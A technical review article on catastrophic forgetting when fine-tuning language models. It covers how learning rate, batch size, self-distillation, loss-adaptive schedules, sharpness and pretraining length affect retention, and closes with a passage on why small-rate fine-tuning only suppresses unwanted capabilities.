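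Lin and colleagues concede that neither small learning rates nor any other method they tried removes all the damage. One of their baselines averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. At the lower rate, this raised Gemma's general score from 67.3% to 76.4%, so plain SFT had probably lowered the score by at least nine points. The averaged model also lost most of its medical skill. They also tried a penalty on divergence from the base model, which made almost no difference at any learning rate. Their penalty was a tenth as strong as the one that Riemer and colleagues found effective on its own, so the two results don't conflict.

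The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters. They lost access to computing resources before they could compare the remedies on more datasets, and they offer no rule for finding the best learning rate.

### Twenty-one settings and nine abilities

Joshi and colleagues offered a rule and ran a much finer search. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001, using batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 at each rate. They ran each of the 21 combinations for two epochs with three random seeds. The new tasks were answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools, and answering questions from the American bar exam.

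They measured retention by testing nine prior abilities: general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, writing code, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, working out what a pronoun refers to, resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) and refusing harmful requests.

Higher learning rates improved learning up to a point and increased forgetting throughout. Among the rates that came within three points of the best new-task score, forgetting ranged from mild to catastrophic on chemistry and tool choice, so a developer who looked only at the new task could have picked any of them.

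The trade-off between learning a new task and keeping prior ability can be lopsided, as in one pair of tool-choice runs. Joshi and colleagues measured prior ability in these runs on the six benchmarks from the self-distillation work instead of all nine abilities. The harsher run, which had the uneven losses described earlier, used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, the model gained 1.03 points less on the new task, or one question on the 97-question test, and kept 9.27 points more of its prior ability.

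The gentler setting also worked when the model learned two tasks in turn. With both stages at 0.00005, SFT on tool choice made the model forget much of the chemistry it had just learned, although its final tool-choice score of 64.3% looked fine. The forgetting began early in the second stage, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. Joshi and colleagues then lowered the rate to 0.00001 and the batch size to 16 for the second stage only. The model learned to choose tools and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as it did with self-distillation.

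### A rule for choosing the settings

The rule adds the learning difference to the retention difference and picks the setting with the highest total:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Delta_{\mathsf{L}} + \Delta_{\mathsf{R}}.$$

For the pair of tool-choice runs, the sums are as follows.

| Setting | $\Delta_{\mathsf{L}}$ | $\Delta_{\mathsf{R}}$ | $\mathcal{U}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005, batch size 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 | 15.4 |
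| 0.00001, batch size 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 | 23.7 |

The first setting scores one point higher than the second on learning alone, but eight points lower under the rule. Joshi and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which picks the setting with the largest gain among those that keep forgetting within a limit, such as two points. The second setting is also the better one under this version.

Adding the two differences gives a point on the new task the same weight as a point on the *average* of all the old ones. With nine abilities in that average, losing 18 points on one of them lowers the total by only two. Something close to this happened on the bar exam, where the SFT run that the rule selected had lost 19 points in mathematics and 23 in instruction following. Anyone who cares about a particular ability would do better to set a separate limit for it.

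Testing nine abilities at 21 settings takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues looked for ways to test less. Because most abilities rose and fell together, testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine on all three tasks. They also tried a search that starts with the smallest batch size and moves to lower learning rates whenever forgetting exceeds two points. It tested four settings per task instead of 21 and found the best one for chemistry and tool choice. For the bar exam, the setting it chose was 2.7 points worse than the best.

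### Self-distillation under the same rule

The rule allows a fairer comparison between SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the on-policy method that uses a copy of the model as its teacher. Joshi and colleagues used the rule to tune both methods and repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model. Each table cell gives the gain on the new task, then the drop in prior abilities.

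| Model | New task | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool choice | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chemistry | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tool choice | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bar exam | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

The methods were about equal on chemistry and tool choice. On the bar exam, both models learned more and forgot less with SDFT, so careful tuning did not eliminate the difference. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates and usually did less damage when the rate was too high. It still needed tuning for retention, because it also led to catastrophic forgetting at some settings that scored well on the new task.

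The tool-choice scores deserve some caution because Joshi and colleagues had so few questions that they had to use the same ones to select settings and to report results. They also had trouble reproducing all the forgetting reported in the SDFT work. In their sweep, picking the run with the best tool-choice score happened to give the same mild forgetting as using the joint rule.

### Why free-form answers suffer most

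At the highest learning rate, scores for prior abilities fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that required a free-form response, depending on the task and method, and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Lin and colleagues saw a similar difference at a learning rate of 0.000005, where scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense fell less than those on coding and mathematics.

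An MMLU score that stays above 70% suggests that the model has kept much of its general knowledge, since guessing would give only 25%. But MMLU doesn't test whether a model can write a working program, so a stable MMLU score is no evidence that a model whose code score is falling still has the underlying ability to code.

Long answers are also more sensitive to small losses in accuracy. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and fine-tuning lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 97%. The chance of getting them all right falls from 61% to 22%, while accuracy on a test that needs only one step falls by two percentage points. A steep drop in free-form scores could therefore come from slight damage to the ability itself or from a change in how the model writes.

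Fixed-option scores can also fall. In the harsher of the two tool-choice runs, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 47.9% to 36.1%. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors, and its MMLU accuracy dropped by 19.6 points, twice the drop in its instruction following.

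### Do small rates preserve more because they teach less?

The main objection to the evidence for small learning rates is that they may reduce forgetting partly by leaving the new task half learned, just as a rate of zero would prevent forgetting by preventing any learning.

Some results rule this out because the higher learning rate didn't produce more learning. At the lower rate, Llama-3.1-8B learned more of the MMLU material and Gemma learned medical calculations slightly better.

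The bar exam results fit the objection much better. SFT gained 23.3 points at the setting the joint rule chose, but Joshi and colleagues could get only 7.3 points from it when they limited forgetting to two or even three points. SDFT gained 18.5 points within the three-point limit.

The work on invented authors suggests the same conclusion. Each cell below gives accuracy on questions about these authors, then the average drop on four general benchmarks.

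| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| SFT | 83.5 / 9.6 | 83.3 / 9.0 |
| SFT at a small rate | 65.8 / 1.5 | 69.5 / 1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 / 2.5 | 63.3 / 4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / 7.4 | 82.0 / 5.3 |
| Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3 / −0.1 | 84.3 / 1.2 |

At the small learning rate, Qwen3-4B improved 41% as much as it did with ordinary SFT and forgot 16% as much, so it forgot less for each point it gained. This doesn't settle whether most forgetting comes from too large a learning rate, because forgetting may speed up as a model approaches full accuracy, and the small-rate model never got that far.

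TALR did even worse at teaching the new facts. It gives little weight to hard tokens, and an invented name is by definition a hard token, so TALR is slow to learn it. Medical calculations contain few such tokens, which probably explains why TALR did better there.

The obvious way to make up for a small learning rate is to train for longer. Joshi and colleagues tried a third epoch, which did not fully make up for a lower rate, but this was a weak test. A third epoch adds only half as many steps again, while matching the limit on weight movement at a rate three times higher would take three times as many steps. Lin and colleagues trained for much longer, and Gemma's medical accuracy at a rate of 0.000001 peaked around the twelfth epoch. Zheng and colleagues also taught a model new facts thoroughly at a small rate, using a long run on fictional biographies. Longer training doesn't always work,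 though, as Chen and colleagues found when they trained a model on its own answers at a low rate.

### What low-rank adapters add to the objection

The same worry arose earlier about LoRA. Biderman, Portes and colleagues named their 2024 paper after the trade-off, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Prashant and colleagues summarise it by saying that confining the updates to a few directions reduces forgetting but also hurts performance in the new domain.

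Later comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning depend heavily on the settings. In the runs on invented authors, LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning and forgot somewhat less. In the medical runs at a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA averaged only 18.1%, against 53.4% for full fine-tuning. But Lin and colleagues report both methods at the same learning rate, and LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times higher, so their LoRA models had probably barely started to learn.

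LoRA doesn't guarantee retention either, as the large losses in the adapter runs by Riemer and colleagues show.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues try to avoid the choice between learning and retention by changing the rate during training. Their schedule, called FINCH, sets the rate at step $i$ to

$$\eta_i = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i + \varepsilon}},$$

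where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i$ is a running average of the training loss and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. A loss of 4 gives half the base rate, and a loss of 0.25 gives twice the base rate. The rate therefore starts low, while the new material still surprises the model, and rises as the model learns it, up to a cap of 0.00005. Every token keeps its full weight, so the model can still learn new names.

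The idea comes from a bound on how much the loss on old data can rise in one step:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\, \eta_i \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i} + C_2\, \eta_i^2\, \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The proof shows that the gradient can't exceed a constant times the square root of the loss. Under the plain update rule, a high loss therefore allows a large step, which can do more harm to old abilities. Dividing the rate by $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i}$ keeps the bound level throughout training.

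Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover the Adam-type optimizer used in the experiments. Under Adam, a high loss doesn't lead to larger steps in the way they assume in the proof, so the schedule may have worked for another reason, such as its gentle start.

With FINCH, both models learned about the invented authors as well as they did with ordinary SFT and forgot very little. Across the two models and three tasks (the invented authors, chemistry, and following instructions in Galician), general scores fell by a net total of 3.9 points with FINCH and 61.9 with SFT. However, Qwen3-4B's stated confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, though the decline was smaller than with SFT.

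Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary SFT by its score on the new task, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. A fixed learning rate between their ordinary and small rates might have done nearly as well as FINCH. It is hard to say how much the varying rate contributes until someone compares the schedule with SFT tuned for retention.

### When the smaller rate does more harm

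Training on long chains of reasoning can reverse the usual pattern. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with detailed reasoning written by a larger model. The table gives its accuracy in percent on mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each epoch is 80 steps.

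| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| One epoch at 0.00005 | 90.5 | 42.2 | 54.3 |
| One epoch at 0.00001 | 82.2 | 34.4 | 40.5 |
| Eight-epoch run at 0.00005, step 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| Same run, step 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Same run, step 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 68.4 |

After one epoch, the model trained at the smaller rate had learned less and forgotten more. In the longer run, scores fell sharply within 20 steps, then recovered and ended higher than before fine-tuning. At a lower rate, a model presumably moves through this dip more slowly, so it is still near the bottom after one epoch. A second epoch at 0.00001 raised instruction following only to 41.6%. Ren and colleagues did not report whether scores would also recover in a much longer run at that rate.

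The early collapse looks more like a breakdown in behaviour than a loss of ability. At step 20, the model's responses to the instruction-following test averaged 28,300 tokens, up from 3,700 before training and close to the limit of 32,768. It had learned to write long responses without learning when to end them. Twenty steps later, after training only on mathematics, its coding score was higher than before training. Training on so few mathematics problems is unlikely to have retaught it to program.

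Too high a learning rate still harmed the model in this setting. When training ran for 16 epochs at a constant rate of 0.0001, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

The data also mattered when the learning rate was fixed. With the same default training settings, training on lower-quality mathematics solutions reduced the model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4% and its instruction-following score from 64.2% to 52.8%, and made its mathematics slightly worse. Training on the detailed reasoning improved all three. That reasoning was off-policy too, since it came from another model, so neither the learning rate nor the source of the answers explains the difference.

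## Why smaller steps change a model less at the same training loss

Researchers usually compare learning rates by training every model on the same number of examples, so a model trained at a lower rate has often learned less by the end. To isolate the effect of the rate, they have to compare models that fit the new data equally well.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 1 billion parameters (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3), each at several learning rates. They used Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations in which people had marked the better of two responses, and trained only on the better ones. After a warm-up of 20 steps, each run kept a constant rate, so differences in schedule couldn't affect the comparison. Training continued until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving, or for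 30,000 steps. During training, they recorded the training loss and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

Every run lost some general ability. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more. The models had fitted the training data equally well, so those trained at lower rates can't have kept more ability by learning less from it.

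The fine-tuned models were tested in a chat format that wasn't used for the original models, which may account for part of the drop from the original scores. The format can't explain the gap between learning rates, because it was the same for all the fine-tuned models. A more serious limitation is that a model can reach a low training loss partly by memorising its examples. Rofin and colleagues matched training loss to isolate the effect of the rate, and they acknowledge that their results don't show how to balance forgetting against performance on new examples.

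### Measuring how far the features drift

They also measured how far the models' internal features drifted by comparing the activations of the original and fine-tuned models at the same layer. At each layer, activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For each model, they found the $k$ directions of greatest variation, which together span a subspace. Their measure of drift, the mean principal angle, is the average of the angles between the two subspaces.

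Let the rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ be those directions in the original and fine-tuned models. The mean principal angle is

$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos\!\big(\sigma_i(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top})\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product, which equals the cosine of the $i$-th angle between the subspaces. Suppose $k = 2$, the models share one direction, and fine-tuning has turned the other by 60 degrees out of the original plane. The singular values are 1 and 0.5, the angles are 0 and 60 degrees, and their mean is 30 degrees, or about 0.52 radians. Identical models have an angle of zero.

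At the same training loss, models trained at higher learning rates had larger angles. Rofin and colleagues checked the angle as a measure of drift on Gemma 3 using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Drift measured with the autoencoders correlated almost perfectly with the angle.

A large angle shows that the model's representations have changed, but not that the model has lost a capability. If fine-tuning has only rotated the information, a new linear probe could still recover it. The evidence on forgetting in this work comes from test scores, so it concerns retention more directly than persistence.

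### What a larger step costs

Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 steps of fine-tuning because the angle grew fastest at the start and the differences between learning rates appeared early. For each update, they measured the loss and the angle at points along the straight line from the model's old weights to its new ones.

On average, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the line. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, because the gradient gives the best direction at the start of the step and becomes less accurate further along. Doubling the size of a step therefore roughly doubles the drift but less than doubles the improvement in the loss.

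Let $\ell(\alpha)$ be the loss after the model has gone a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along an update. The drift for each unit of improvement is proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\ell(0) - \ell(\alpha)}.$$

If the loss curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like the side of a bowl, this ratio rises with $\alpha$.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every step of size $s$ causes a drift of $s$ and lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$.

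| Step size | Loss reduction per step | Drift per unit of loss | Steps to lower the loss by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 1.005 | about 101 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.05 | about 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 | about 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Reducing the step size from 1 to 0.1 nearly halves the drift and takes about five times as many steps. Reducing it again to 0.01 removes less than 5% of the remaining drift and takes nearly ten times as many steps as 0.1 does. On this account, a developer gains a lot by lowering the step size until steps stop overshooting, and very little by going much lower. Some drift remains however small the steps are, just as one part of Lin and colleagues' bound on forgetting doesn't shrink with the step size.

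The argument holds for a single update if the loss curve is convex and drift grows in proportion to the step. For a whole run it is heuristic, because it assumes that the drift from successive steps adds up, and later steps can turn features back towards where they started. Runs at different rates also soon reach different weights, where the loss may curve differently. The measurements are averages over early steps in the two OLMo models.

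Random movement could also explain part of the difference. In the earlier crude model, where every step goes in a random direction, a run with ten times the learning rate and a tenth as many steps would still move a weight about 3.2 times as far. This extra change would do nothing for the new task. Random movement is probably not the main cause of forgetting, though, because Joshi and colleagues found that runs that ruined earlier abilities had moved the weights about as far as runs that preserved them.

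### The case that the rate only trades learning for forgetting

*CapTrack* (2026) fine-tuned models with low-rank adapters (LoRA) of rank 8, 16 and 32 at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00001. At every rank, higher learning rates improved performance on the new task but increased forgetting. Increasing the rank had a similar effect. The paper concludes that tuning such settings does little to reduce forgetting without also limiting learning.

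This result is compatible with that of Rofin and colleagues. *CapTrack* kept the other training settings fixed, so models trained at higher rates also learned more, and the comparison can't show which rate would cause less forgetting for the same amount of learning. Its rates were also very low for LoRA. In the illustration above, drift per unit of loss barely changes between the two smallest step sizes. A sweep limited to that range would look like a simple trade-off between learning and forgetting, even if larger steps did disproportionate harm.

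*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When each method used the learning rate at which it learned best, LoRA showed its familiar pattern of learning less and forgetting less. But when the comparison included other rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. The paper's main claim is that full fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining, so forgetting depends on the choice of optimizer as well as the learning rate.

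### Lazy training and feature learning

Theorists distinguish two ways in which a network can fit new data. In the lazy regime, its internal features hardly change, and training mostly adjusts how the network combines them. The output is then close to a linear function of the change in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the features themselves change to suit the new task. Rofin and colleagues propose that low rates keep fine-tuning close to the lazy regime, while high rates lead the model to learn features for the new task and overwrite some of the old ones. The difference is one of degree, since the angle grew during fine-tuning at low rates too.

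The effect also appears in a diagonal linear network, which is simple enough to inspect completely. The network multiplies each of 100 inputs by its own coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient is a product, $w_i = u_i v_i$, and training adjusts $u_i$ and $v_i$ separately. The old task uses roughly inputs 23 to 66 and the new one inputs 0 to 45. There are fewer training examples than inputs, so many sets of coefficients fit the new data perfectly.

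The researchers trained networks with small and large steps until the loss was almost zero. With large steps, the network lost much of what it had stored in the coefficients that only the old task used. With small steps, it fitted the new data just as well and stayed closer to its old coefficients.

A little algebra shows how the step size can make this difference. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$, one step changes $u_i$ to $u_i - \eta v_i g_i$ and $v_i$ to $v_i - \eta u_i g_i$. Squaring and subtracting gives

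$$u_{i,\text{new}}^2 - v_{i,\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g_i^2)\,(u_i^2 - v_i^2).$$

The difference between the two squares reflects where training started. With infinitely small steps, it never changes. At ten times the learning rate, each step shrinks it a hundred times as much for the same gradient, so even a run with a tenth as many steps shrinks it about ten times as much overall. Rofin and colleagues cite earlier theory in which large steps push these networks into feature learning by weakening the influence of the starting point.

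The toy model uses plain gradient descent and has no attention or nonlinear layers. It shows that the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to language, but it can't predict how large the effect should be in a language model.

### When a small rate stops being small enough

How large a step can safely be depends on how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. The usual measure is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, the sharpness is $\lambda$ and the plain update rule gives

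$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w.$$

At a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 100, one step takes the weight exactly to the minimum. If the sharpness is 250 instead, the step overshoots and leaves the weight one and a half times as far from the minimum, on the other side. Training becomes unstable once the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. These numbers don't carry over to Adam, which rescales each weight's steps, but there too a rate that suits one model can be too high for a sharper one.

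Sharpness also matters for forgetting more directly. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the pretraining loss and approximate its rise after fine-tuning as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{PT}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the weights move a distance of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10, the loss rises by 0.05. With a curvature of 100, it rises by 0.5. This would help explain why distance alone predicts forgetting so poorly.

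In tests on models with 60 million parameters, the approximation was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but usually overestimated forgetting at higher ones. It is therefore less reliable for the high-rate runs that cause the most damage.

The two accounts concern the curvature of different losses. Watts and colleagues use the loss on pretraining text, which reflects the capabilities that fine-tuning could damage, while the argument about drift per step uses the loss on the fine-tuning data. Rofin and colleagues assume that a model in a sharp region of one loss tends to be in a sharp region of the other.

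One experiment tested whether a sharper starting model acts like a higher learning rate. It kept the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and started from different checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during pretraining. Later checkpoints were sharper, and they overshot more at each step and drifted more, as a single model does when its learning rate is raised.

### Longer pretraining and easier damage

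A fixed learning rate can become too high if the developer pretrains the model for longer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, tuning the learning rate for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed roughly as well as a model pretrained on half as much text. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

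The problem appeared in the 1-billion-parameter model at about 2,500 training tokens per parameter. It did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, even after 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. If this ratio matters, larger models might have the same problem when trained on much more text, but the experiments don't establish a threshold.

To study the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also harmed longer-trained models more. At first, the benefits of more pretraining outweighed this extra sensitivity, but in many cases the harm eventually became larger than the benefits.

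Longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to fine-tuning, and whether a lower learning rate helps depends on the new task. If the best rate for learning the task falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, the smaller steps offset the extra sensitivity. If it falls slowly, the model still learns the task well but loses more of its general ability. If it doesn't fall at all, the model gets worse at both. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned 30-million-parameter models on six datasets, choosing the learning rate that worked best for each new task. With enough pretraining, performance on general text got worse for four of the datasets, and performance on the new task got worse for two. A lower rate could delay the damage, but the model would then learn the new task less well.

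They also offer a theory in which the problem comes from learning more features. In a two-layer linear network, pretraining learns features in order of strength. Each new feature makes the model more accurate but also gives noise another way to do harm. After noise of variance $\gamma^2$ on every weight of a network with $d$ dimensions, learning the $n$-th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, changes the pretraining loss by at least

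$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.1. For a strong feature of 0.5, the result is −0.2, so learning it can still help. For a weak feature of 0.05, the result is +0.0025, so the model would have performed better without it. This theory doesn't depend on the pretraining learning-rate schedule.

### Does learning-rate decay in pretraining cause it?

Rofin and colleagues attribute more of the problem to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which developers usually do because it improves the model's predictions. Gradient descent tends to increase sharpness until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so lowering the rate allows sharpness to rise further. Theorists call this limit the edge of stability. It is well established for simpler training methods, but the evidence for language models is less direct because developers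 train them with noisy batches and Adam-type optimizers.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. The model's estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints for 500 steps at a fixed learning rate, forgetting and feature drift increased at the same point in pretraining. If the amount of pretraining text were the only cause, both should have grown throughout the constant phase.

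Computing the real sharpness of a large model takes too much computation, so they estimated it by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. They checked this estimate against the real value only in a model with 14 million parameters. The estimate also closely resembles the test of sensitivity to noise that Springer and colleagues used, so rising sharpness, measured this way, is partly another description of the same problem.

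A direct test did not show that lowering the learning rate causes the change in sharpness. Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining a late SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, keeping the learning rate constant in one run and lowering it to zero over the second half of the other. Sharpness changed similarly in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that changing the pretraining data disturbed it, and they don't claim to have proved causation. Data could also have affected sharpness in the original runs, because developers sometimes change the mixture of text for the final phase, as OLMo 2's did.

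Longer experiments with different schedules give the explanation better support. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, some with a constant rate after warm-up and others with a falling one. In the 1-billion-parameter models, lowering the rate led to two to three times as much sharpness, measured as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one. The constant-rate models predicted text slightly worse before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, with the rate tuned for each model, they beat the best alternative by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. These gains are small, and they reflect overall performance after fine-tuning, not forgetting alone.

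Watts and colleagues measured forgetting directly, comparing models at the same fine-tuning loss. For 60-million-parameter models, lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of pretraining gave the best balance between learning code and retaining general ability, although lowering it over the last 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning.

The researchers also reduced sharpness without relying on the schedule, using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. In the 60-million-parameter models, learning code raised the loss on general text by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM and 0.5 after ordinary pretraining. They had tried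 fine-tuning learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, so a lower rate alone didn't make up for the sharper starting model.

Applying SAM only late in training also reduced forgetting in OLMo-2-1B by 22% to 35% on three datasets, but it did not help when the model learned from text about music. Flatness therefore protects a model against some kinds of new data better than others.

Learning-rate decay can't fully explain the growth in sensitivity either. In the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained, the learning rate always fell to zero, yet sensitivity still grew with the amount of text. Both explanations could be right, since a longer run with a gradually falling rate also spends more steps at low rates, giving sharpness more time to rise.

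### Feature interference as a rival explanation

Another theory blames the narrowness of the new data. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, start from the idea that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles to each other, an arrangement called superposition. An activation is then a sum $h = \sum_i a_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its strength. Reading off feature $i$ gives

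$$f_i^{\top} h = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\, f_i^{\top} f_j.$$

The last sum is interference from other features. It stays small in pretraining because the text is so varied that any two features rarely appear together.

Suppose that two features, $a$ and $b$, appear together in every example of a narrow fine-tuning dataset. Separating them no longer lowers the training loss, and merging them into one direction frees space for other features. When a general question involves only $a$, the merged direction represents it as half $a$ and half $b$. The false signal for $b$ makes answers associated with $b$ more likely, and right answers that had only a narrow lead are the first to change. For example, if the right answer led by 0.3 and the false signal adds 0.5 to a competitor, the model gives the wrong answer.

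According to the theory, mixing in varied text protects a model because it keeps the features from always appearing together. The theory relies on strong simplifications, including idealised weights in which each feature has its own row. Its main experimental support comes from a training loss that penalises shifts towards competing answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang report that this remedy beat existing ones on both new and general tasks across 14 fine-tuning tasks, in three families of models. However, the remedy also trains on a broad set of general examples, which is known to reduce forgetting by itself, so it could have worked for reasons other than the one the theory gives.

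The theory's account of why features merge doesn't involve the learning rate, so by itself it can't explain why two models trained on the same data to the same loss forget different amounts. A fixed limit on how much a model can store can't explain this by itself either. Either idea could be part of the explanation if many solutions fit the new data and larger steps are more likely to reach one that merges old features. Measuring the mean principal angle can't test this, because two features can merge inside a subspace that hardly turns. A better test would track the angles between known pairs of features in models trained at different rates to the same loss.

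## Why fine-tuning at small learning rates fails to remove unwanted capabilities

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to remove private facts, toxic language or dangerous knowledge. The model can lower its loss on the new examples either by losing the unwanted capability or by no longer using it. Once the unwanted output stops, the gradient shrinks, and further training changes the model little. Small updates that preserve a model's programming skills while it learns medicine will therefore tend to preserve an unwanted skill too.

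### Teaching a story model to stop writing twists

Jain and colleagues tested this on their 91-million-parameter story models. Each story in the pretraining data came with an instruction that listed features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. The researchers tried to delete the ability to write twists in three ways:

- **Filtering** fine-tunes the model only on stories without twists.
- **Filtering with randomisation** also adds a request for a twist to the instructions of stories that have none, which teaches the model to ignore the request.
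- **Filtering with mix and match** replaces requests for foreshadowing with requests for a twist, which teaches the model to answer them with foreshadowing.

They ran each method at a medium and a small learning rate. The table gives the full results of the retraining test described earlier. Each result is the share of stories that had a twist when the prompt asked for one.

| Deletion method | Rate | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
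|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Medium | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| With randomisation | Medium | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| With mix and match | Medium | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | Small | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| With randomisation | Small | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| With mix and match | Small | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control model | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The "small" labels are inferred from the order of the rows. The starting figures support this inference, because Jain and colleagues found that larger learning rates suppressed twists more.

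Plain filtering suppressed twists least, presumably because its data never paired a request for a twist with a story that lacked one.

The two randomised models started at 12%, but they may not have written any real twists. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model that judged the stories was only 92% accurate on test stories, so it probably mislabelled a few stories as having twists. Although the two randomised models had apparently stopped writing twists altogether, at first they relearned faster than the control.

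Probes gave a similar result. For each feature, the researchers trained a linear probe on activations averaged over the last ten tokens of a story. At the small rate, none of the methods removed a meaningful amount of information about twists. The medium rate removed somewhat more, but the fine-tuned models were still closer to the original than to the control. Probes for foreshadowing, morals and bad endings worked about equally well on every model, so the small loss was specific to twists.

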